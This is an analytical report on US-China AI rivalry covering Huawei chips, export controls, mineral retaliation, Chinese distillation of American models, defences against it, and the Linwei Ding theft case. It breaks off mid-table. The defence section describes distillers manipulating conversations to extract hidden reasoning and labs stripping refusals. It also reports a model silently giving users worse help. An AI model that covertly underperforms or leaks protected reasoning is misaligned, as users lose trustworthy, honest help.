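To match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips, a Chinese company would need 320,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs and 2.3 times the electricity, about 466 megawatts instead of 201. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $186 million a year. That is affordable for a company that would otherwise pay about $4 billion for the Nvidia chips (at $40,000 each, Epoch AI's figure for a B300), and China has plenty of power stations. Getting enough chips would be harder, because 320,000 is three-quarters of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

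The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due by the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reported that Huawei planned to show a 1,024-chip version at a conference in Jinan in October. At full size, Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and data travelling between distant chips has to cross shared links that may be congested. Programmers need to divide the work so that most data moves between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well this works.

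### Training on Chinese chips

The comparison above assumes that software uses both kinds of chip equally well, which favors Huawei because Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is far more mature than Huawei's, CANN. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

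Other developers have succeeded with less ambitious models. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascends. iFlytek says it trains its Spark models on Huawei hardware, and Z.ai said the same of its image generator GLM-Image in January 2026. These examples show that training a large model on Chinese chips is possible. They are weaker evidence that doing so is competitive, because none of the three was a leader even among Chinese models, and Huawei has an interest in advertising its success.

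Running a finished model is easier. Tao (2026) notes in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that a widely used open-source program now supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems. Tao's newspaper, the state-owned Global Times, also quoted a Chinese industry expert, Xiang Ligang, who thought the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" but that China could compete on cheap, practical AI. Hardware comparisons also support this view. On Epoch AI's assumed prices, a 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300 but less than a third of the computing power.

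Huawei's software should improve with use, because every laboratory that moves work to Ascend chips finds faults that Huawei can fix. Chinese laboratories are also probably more willing than American ones to explain their model designs to a chipmaker. But according to Epoch AI, they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

Beijing has tried to change that preference. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. That November, Reuters reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money. The Financial Times reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres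 that used Chinese chips. A cut that large roughly offsets the extra cost of running Ascends.

The H200 was harder for China to refuse because it is far better for training than anything Huawei makes. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary relief for companies short of training compute and thought China still aimed for self-sufficiency. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026).

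Most of the rest stopped in Hong Kong. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November, waiting for Beijing's approval (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Those chips have about two-thirds of the computing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* pointed out. The servers alone would draw nearly 800 megawatts.

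Beijing is giving up a great deal of AI capability to protect Huawei, which already has more orders than it can fill. Beijing may be planning for a time when Huawei can make enough chips and needs customers whose software runs on them. It may also expect Washington to cut off the H200 again. Tao reported that shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, had stopped by the end of November, and that companies that had counted on them had to revise their plans.

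Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, claims that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that his company's share there fell to zero. Both men benefit from these claims, which advertise Huawei's success and support Nvidia's case for looser controls. Neither claim accounts for the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy from smugglers or rent.

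### Did the controls cause China's self-reliance?

China was trying to build its own chip industry before the American controls on AI chips, which is evidence against the strong version of Nvidia's argument that the controls pushed it to do so. China set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014. A year later, its "Made in China 2025" plan called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025. Huawei announced the Ascend line and released the first version of CANN in 2018, four years before the controls on AI chips.

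Washington briefly cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018, put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and ended Huawei's access to TSMC in 2020. These measures were part of why Huawei had good reason to look for Chinese suppliers well before October 2022. But the fund and the 2025 targets are older than all of them.

The weaker claim that controls sped up a policy China already had is much more plausible. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The controls also gave Huawei customers. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia for years, regardless of their government's industrial plans, and would hardly have put up with Huawei's CANN software if they could have bought Nvidia's H100s.

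Beijing's coolness towards the H20 and the H200 also counts against the strong version of Nvidia's argument, which holds that China wants self-reliance only because of the controls. If that were true, Beijing would have welcomed both chips. A defender of the argument could plausibly reply that the controls had already pushed Beijing towards self-reliance by then, because no government would trust a supplier that had cut it off before.

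The controls also limited what China's greater effort could achieve. Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough HBM Huawei could have made over five million 910Cs in 2026, more than three times as many chips as Epoch AI now expects. Their estimate is probably too high, because they favour strict controls and assume that SMIC could have devoted all its leading-edge capacity to Ascends. Even half that number would mean that Huawei has lost more from the memory shortage than it has gained so far from the extra customers.

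### Rare earths and other minerals

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. The country refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals whose uses include powerful magnets for electric cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. Other countries also mine them, but refineries take years to build.

Beijing has often used this power in response to specific American measures. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced its controls on HBM, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths. The licence requirement worked, at least in part. According to Patel and colleagues, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to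 restart mineral shipments.

In October 2025, after Washington extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, Beijing greatly expanded its own. It added five more rare earths and claimed authority over goods made abroad with even traces of Chinese material. Baskaran (2025), in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, called these China's strictest such controls yet. The claim over foreign-made goods closely resembled America's foreign direct product rule for chips. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures and the mineral ban for a year. It still required licences for the first seven rare earths, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and still banned sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends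 suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

The truce did not prevent smaller clashes. In June 2026 the United States added companies to its list of firms it links to the Chinese military. Two weeks later China restricted exports to ten American companies and barred 46 from government procurement (Seth, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, 2026). The ten included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply. Shanghai Metals Market, in *China Hits Back*, judged the step largely symbolic for magnet exports but a real threat to American efforts to become independent. Washington's limits on chipmaking machines likewise serve to keep the other side from building its own replacement.

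Beijing's actions after the November 2026 chip rule were milder than its words. On 17 November the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry*, 2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). A week later, it extended the suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

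But the extension lasts only two months, until 27 January 2027 (Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). On 9 November, China similarly extended its suspension of the October rare-earth controls until 10 January, a move that AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) connected to talks on a lasting trade deal. Both suspensions end before 17 February, when data centres with large Chinese customers must have their American licences. If the talks go badly, Beijing can bring back both sets of controls by letting the suspensions expire.

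## Distillation of American models by Chinese laboratories

A laboratory short of chips can save some computing by training its model on the answers of a stronger one. American laboratories use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own large models. They object when Chinese rivals secretly distill those models through false accounts, in violation of their terms of service. Nearly all the evidence about these campaigns comes from the American government and from American companies that compete with the accused. The evidence that copying took place is much stronger than the evidence of how much the copiers gained.

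### How one model learns from another

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one. To distil a "teacher" model, a developer sends it prompts, collects the answers and adjusts the weights of a "student" until the student finds those answers likely. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

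$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where p_S is the probability that the student gives to a token after the prompt and the answer so far. The loss would be zero if the student were certain of every token the teacher wrote.

The technique that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015 also uses the teacher's own probabilities, p_T, for every token v in the vocabulary:

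$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the teacher is about to name the faulty part of a program and gives "parser" a probability of 60%, "lexer" 30% and "cache" 10%. With the full loss, the student learns all three probabilities from one example. With text alone, it sees only one of the words in each answer and would need about 270 answers to the same prompt to estimate the 60% to within three points. The two losses are equal on average, so text can in principle train a student just as well, but the student needs far more of it.

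An outside customer normally sees only the text a model produces. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026), Nathan Lambert therefore prefers to call the practice training on synthetic data. Lambert used other models' outputs when he helped build Olmo 3, an American open model.

### What the student learns

Lambert describes the benefits as uneven. A laboratory with no training programme of its own for a skill can improve quickly by copying the model that leads in it. But researchers have often found that training on a particular model's answers makes the new model worse, and they cannot easily predict when this will happen.

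The most valuable text for distillation is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before it answers. A final answer to a hard problem may be only one line long, which gives the student model little to imitate. Anthropic compared full traces with summaries of them by training students on each, using output from Claude Opus 4.8, and testing them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that students scored 80.4% after training on full traces and 71.8% after training on summaries, a difference of 43 problems. Withholding full traces therefore makes distillation less effective, though students trained on summaries still do rather well.

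Records of agents at work are valuable for a similar reason. The web has many finished programs but few step-by-step records of someone looking for a bug, running a command, misreading the result and trying again.

The gains from reinforcement learning are harder to obtain through distillation. The best models are trained by attempting large numbers of problems and learning from which attempts succeed. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, and Lambert points out that another model's attempts can't replace them. Another model can still help with other parts of the process, such as grading. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and that Alibaba used it to help build training environments for its models. Both uses make reinforcement learning cheaper without copying Claude's answers.

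### How laboratories get access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories mostly reach Claude through resellers known as "transfer stations", which run thousands of accounts under false identities and sometimes pay with stolen cards. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Many customers presumably just want to use Claude, and *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours a tough line on China, cautions that using a transfer station does not make a customer a distiller.

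### The accusations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in early 2025, when it said that DeepSeek had extracted its models' reasoning around the time of R1's release. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China a year later that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts on Gemini.

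Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three laboratories: MiniMax (13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and found that data attached to the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It observed MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

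In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to distill Claude. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven laboratories and gave figures for five. The periods differ, so the last column converts the figures into daily averages:

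| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Of the other two, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company.

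The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so they can't be added. Even if all 28.8 million of the earlier exchanges fell in May and June, Alibaba made another 122 million between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. That is more than three times the rate in Anthropic's letter to the senators, so either Alibaba sped up or Anthropic found accounts it had missed.

The laboratories also used Claude for purposes other than collecting training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of them for training. Alibaba used Claude as an ordinary programming assistant for its research.

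The relays exposed Chinese secrets to an American company. Anthropic describes a Moonshot user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who uploaded footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Some requests that came through DeepSeek contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

### The joint advisory

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They went further than Anthropic in calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

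In their section on DeepSeek, the agencies list 12 American models that they say the company distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the 12 came out later, including Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July) and GPT-5 (August), so DeepSeek cannot have used them to train R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies give, which ends in mid-2025.

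The list makes more sense if the agencies meant the updates to R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. In that case, though, most of it is irrelevant to the original R1, the model that alarmed Washington. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure covers only V3's final training run and excludes earlier research, so it is not the full cost whether or not DeepSeek used distillation.

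The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI allows anyone to build on. The agencies also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report gives little support for this. It says that the Chinese campaigns were aimed at Anthropic's Opus models and that only one distillation case involved Fable, an attempt by Z.ai, which gave up. Fable 5 was new in June and K3 came out on 16 July, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last weeks of K3's training. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, but they don't cite any for this claim.

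These errors suggest that the agencies assembled the advisory carelessly, but they don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic supports with much more detailed evidence. The advisory's boldest claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese development, is an inference from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. The agencies do not measure how much distillation improved any model.

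### How much text is 151 million exchanges?

The agencies' argument is most likely to hold for Alibaba, whose figure is the largest, but whether it does depends on the length of each exchange. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the February campaigns. At that rate, Alibaba's total would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But an agent usually resends the whole history of its task at every step, so much of that text may be repetition. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens of new text, the total without repetition would be about 300 billion.

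Alibaba reported a training corpus of about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, its main model of 2025. The text Alibaba collected from Claude would equal 0.8% of that corpus under the low assumption and 4% to 10% under Lambert's.

Comparing the collected answers with the whole training corpus understates their value, however. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of general text, then on a much smaller set of worked examples that teach it to reason, use tools and follow instructions. The set of examples for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. Even 300 billion tokens would be more than Alibaba needed for this stage. Claude's answers could therefore provide most of a Qwen model's training in working as an agent, even though they would be a tiny part of its total training data.

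### Is distillation the core?

Lambert concluded in February that distillation was not a crucial factor even in the later stages of Chinese training, and that its effect was hard to convert into months of the American lead. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably the work of a small team and would have a negligible effect, but that MiniMax's and Moonshot's exchanges could make a meaningful difference.

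That judgement needs some revision because the figures have grown. In July, DeepSeek made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Lambert's other argument has held up better. Chinese laboratories publish good research on reinforcement learning, and they would need skill in this area, and the chips to use it, even with unlimited access to Claude.

SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, accepts that Chinese engineers have made real gains of their own. It warns that benchmark scores can't separate those gains from the effects of copying, because "convergence does not establish causation." Kimi K3's good results on private tests rule out training on the test problems but not distillation, since a model that had learned general reasoning from Claude would also do well on unseen problems.

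Anthropic has reasons to prefer a high estimate. It competes with these laboratories and has long supported chip controls, which look less effective when Chinese models keep up. Anthropic argues that distillation accounts for a significant part of China's apparent progress, so the controls are working better than they seem. It adds that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. Lambert argues instead that a laboratory that has money but can't buy enough chips can pay for another company's answers, which is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. If Lambert is right, chip controls encourage distillation, which in turn makes them less effective.

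On the available evidence, distillation has probably improved the reasoning and agent skills of several Chinese models considerably, and their base models much less. Only the accused laboratories could measure the effect properly, by training the same model with and without the text harvested from American models.

American defences against distillation may provide a rougher test. If Chinese progress depends mainly on distillation, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027 as their developers lose access to American models. But the November chip rule should have the same effect at the same time, which would make the two causes hard to separate. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model might not arrive until 2027 and that Moonshot might take a year or more between major releases instead of six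 months. It linked the delays to American limits on computing.

### Replies from China, and the charge of hypocrisy

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Evidence traces accounts to named laboratories and, in some cases, to individual staff, so the factual denial is weak. The legal objection is stronger. American copyright protects only human authorship, so a model's answers generally have no copyright to infringe, and American companies have to rely on their contracts and on fraud laws. Those laws cover stolen cards and false identities, but the resellers committed most of that fraud, and prosecutors would have to show that the laboratories knew about it.

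DeepSeek answered the older charge about R1 when *Nature* published its paper on the model in September 2025. It said that it had not trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models, but that web pages in its training data contained text those models had written. This explanation is plausible, since AI-written text was already widespread on the web by 2024, and the misdated list in the advisory does little to disprove it, but it doesn't address the accusations about 2026.

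The headline of the Chinese business magazine Caixin's report, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), instead focuses on Chinese laboratories leaking their users' data to Claude. Beijing has reason to object to this more than to the copying. The leaks also complicate the agencies' claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. Officials may well have known that laboratories distilled American models, but they are unlikely to have approved of sending military surveillance footage to an American company.

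Critics of Anthropic reply that American laboratories built their own models on other people's work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) described the dispute over Claude as a disagreement about what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

This argument has some merit, because a company that defends training on other people's writing without permission is in a weak position to call it theft when others train on its own model's writing. The judge in the authors' case did distinguish between the training, which he found lawful, and the pirated copies. Under a similar distinction, using false accounts and stolen cards would be wrong, but distillation itself would not. Chinese developers also give something back because, as one reader replied to Lambert, they publish their weights and methods, which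 American laboratories are free to use.

### Do distilled models keep their safeguards?

Anthropic's main safety argument is that its protections against misuse do not transfer to a distilled model. Some cannot transfer because they are separate from Claude. Anthropic runs programs called classifiers that check requests and answers for signs of dangerous work, and training another model on Claude's text does not copy them. Claude's tendency to refuse dangerous requests could transfer, but only if the training text contained refusals. Distillers have strong reason to discard refusals, since they teach the new model nothing useful.

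Removing dangerous subjects from the training text may not be enough to make a distilled model safe, because general reasoning is also useful for developing weapons. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about either subject.

Whether a distilled model has safeguards depends on what its developer adds after distillation. Chinese developers can train restrictions into a model when they want to. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to write acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those topics. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that laboratories have released distilled models without protections in proportion to their abilities. Most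 Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can train their protections away, whether or not the models were distilled.

Safeguards can make some skills harder to copy. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking ability. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Z.ai's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

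### Defences and their cost to honest users

The most effective defence so far is to hide the models' reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI withhold the full traces, so distillers try to trick the models into repeating them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such effort, which began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated conversations until the models reproduced the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

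OpenAI and Anthropic now restrict what customers can do with earlier parts of a conversation, because editing them was a common way to extract a model's reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimated in October that its new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

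A cut of that size may not be enough. It would still leave 1.5 million to 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges every three months, and the upper figure is almost as many as in all the campaigns Anthropic exposed in February combined. Distillers can also move to a less protected model, as Z.ai did, and Anthropic admits that one company's defences may achieve little unless others follow.

Measures that hide a model's reasoning from rivals also hide it from customers. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents are charged for the reasoning and need to read it, because it is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. A company that can't see it may not notice a problem until the agent has deleted something. This objection is serious because these customers are the outsiders best placed to catch a misbehaving agent. Summaries of the reasoning help, but they can leave out important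 steps.

Detection places a smaller burden on each user. Anthropic looks for patterns, such as thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It says that its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but that could still be close to a thousand in every million. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so honest customers may be charged for requests that were blocked by mistake. Bans are also easy to evade. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

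Anthropic also bears some of the cost, because it loses paying customers that a developer that did nothing would keep. 许 reports that the company gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which came to trillions of tokens.

The three agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could do more damage than a ban, because a laboratory might not notice that it was training on bad data. But an honest customer mistaken for a distiller, who could complain about being blocked, would not notice the altered answers and might put faulty code into a product.

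Anthropic adopted a similar idea for a different purpose in June 2026. Willison (2026) quoted its announcement that Fable 5 would give people less effective help, without telling them, if they used it to develop competing models. Anthropic's measures against distillation, by contrast, would be visible to users. Willison believed the company had not announced silent interventions before. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but researchers in those organisations would have to wonder whether Claude had caused a failed experiment.

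Sharing intelligence looks more worthwhile, because a campaign that spreads its requests over several providers may look harmless to each of them. The agencies want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, and Anthropic already gives technical indicators to other laboratories and the authorities. The main risk is to privacy, because the records that expose a distiller also describe ordinary customers. Companies should therefore share account patterns but not conversations.

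Sanctions have limited effect on the laboratories. The Commerce Department added SenseTime to the Entity List in 2019 and Z.ai in January 2025, but Anthropic accuses both of distilling Claude after they were listed. A listing does little against a company that gets access under other people's names. Financial sanctions would be harsher, but they could make it risky for American companies to use Kimi or Qwen, cheap open models that many of them rely on. The resellers are a better target because they need payment services and access to cloud platforms outside China.

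Contract terms are the weakest of these tools. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their rules on using outputs to train other models, but someone who opens an account under a false name has already decided to ignore such rules, while American academics and small developers tend to obey them. Lambert recalls that open-model builders used to worry a lot about similar terms, although no company ever took action against the smaller builders.

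To stop distillation, a laboratory could bar outside software from using its best models and offer them only inside its own products. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will do this, because customers who build software on these models would go to a competitor.

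## Theft of trade secrets and model weights

A thief can take a model itself or the methods used to build it, while a distiller has to work from the model's outputs. The best-documented case of AI theft with a Chinese connection is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on its AI data centres.

### The Ding case

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google account. He took 1,255 documents (about 14,000 pages), and prosecutors identified 105 of them as trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trade secrets described Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.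 They did not include any model's weights.

While still at Google, Ding agreed to become chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up, then founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could replicate Google's system. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, he hid this by having an intern swipe his badge at the office while he was in China. Prosecutors said he also set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president to give himself a reference.

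Google missed the copying for more than 18 months. Its software logged six million uploads and downloads a day, and Ding's method removed the labels that the software relied on to flag confidential files. In early December 2023 Google noticed 66 uploaded files. An investigator contacted Ding, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. According to the trial evidence, Google found the rest only after an outsider told it that Ding had pitched his company at an investors' event in Beijing, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to China on a one-way ticket.

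Prosecutors based the link to the Chinese government on Ding's plans to work with two state-controlled entities and on his application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he offered to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. His lawyers said that he took the notes for his own career and never used, sold or passed on any of them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), they also argued that Google had not kept the material secret, since more than 160,000 employees could open many of the files. Government experts testified that the documents would let a reader skip much of a design process that had taken Google over ten years.

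In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria doubted this because the uploads ended in April 2023, while the evidence of dealings with state bodies dated from that autumn, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Ding also downloaded the files to his own computer that December, but the judge found that prosecutors had not presented this to the jury as a theft.

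Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August and upheld the others. Courthouse News reported that he had ruled earlier that prosecutors did not have to prove Beijing sponsored the theft, so they failed to meet a fairly lenient standard. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

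Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. On 1 September he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction.

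On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, which did not require a jury verdict. One was MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived MiraclePlus by presenting Google's technology as his own. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said China's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

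Two newer cases did not involve China. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) records that the State Department first used the same sanctions law in February 2026, against the Russian owner of the company Operation Zero. Operation Zero had bought hacking tools from Peter Williams, an Australian who ran the division that made them at an American defence contractor. Williams was sentenced to more than seven years. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model before taking a job at OpenAI. Disloyal employees of American laboratories may be most likely to benefit a nearby competitor.

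### Weights and know-how

Ding stole know-how, which a company still has to turn into working machines. Weights are already a finished product. The size of a weights file is easy to work out:

$$\text{file size} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Rounding each weight to half a byte shrinks the file to 1.4 terabytes, with a modest loss of quality. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the larger file would take about 75 minutes to copy and the smaller one about 19. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary servers with eight H200s each could hold the smaller version and run it for a few users. American companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but those models are unlikely to be too large for a state to store.

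The thief would also need software that fits the model's design, but a competent laboratory could probably write it.

Stolen weights lose value quickly. China's best models are three to eight months behind American ones, so the weights of a newly released American model would put a Chinese laboratory ahead of its own work for about that long. An unreleased model would be worth more. During that lead, the laboratory could study the complete reasoning that American companies now hide from distillers, train away the model's safeguards and use it for AI research.

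Stolen methods stay useful longer than stolen weights because a laboratory can apply them to every later model. If American laboratories alone had a method that made chips 2.5 times as productive, which is the gain Moonshot claims for Kimi K3, their sevenfold advantage in chips would be equivalent to a 17.5-fold one. If a Chinese laboratory stole the method, the advantage would return to sevenfold, and releasing a new model would not restore the larger one.

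Know-how is also harder to guard than weights. A company can lock weights in a few data centres, but "algorithmic insights" are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, according to a RAND report that extends its earlier work on weights. When Ding's Beijing business partner asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that what a person knew after leaving the job was not. He was partly right, because American law lets engineers take their general skills to a new employer, but it still protects a specific trade secret even if they have memorised it.

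### How secure are the laboratories?

The scale that laboratories and their critics now use comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. The last column gives their rough idea of what such an attacker can spend on one operation:

| Level | Should stop | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
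| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
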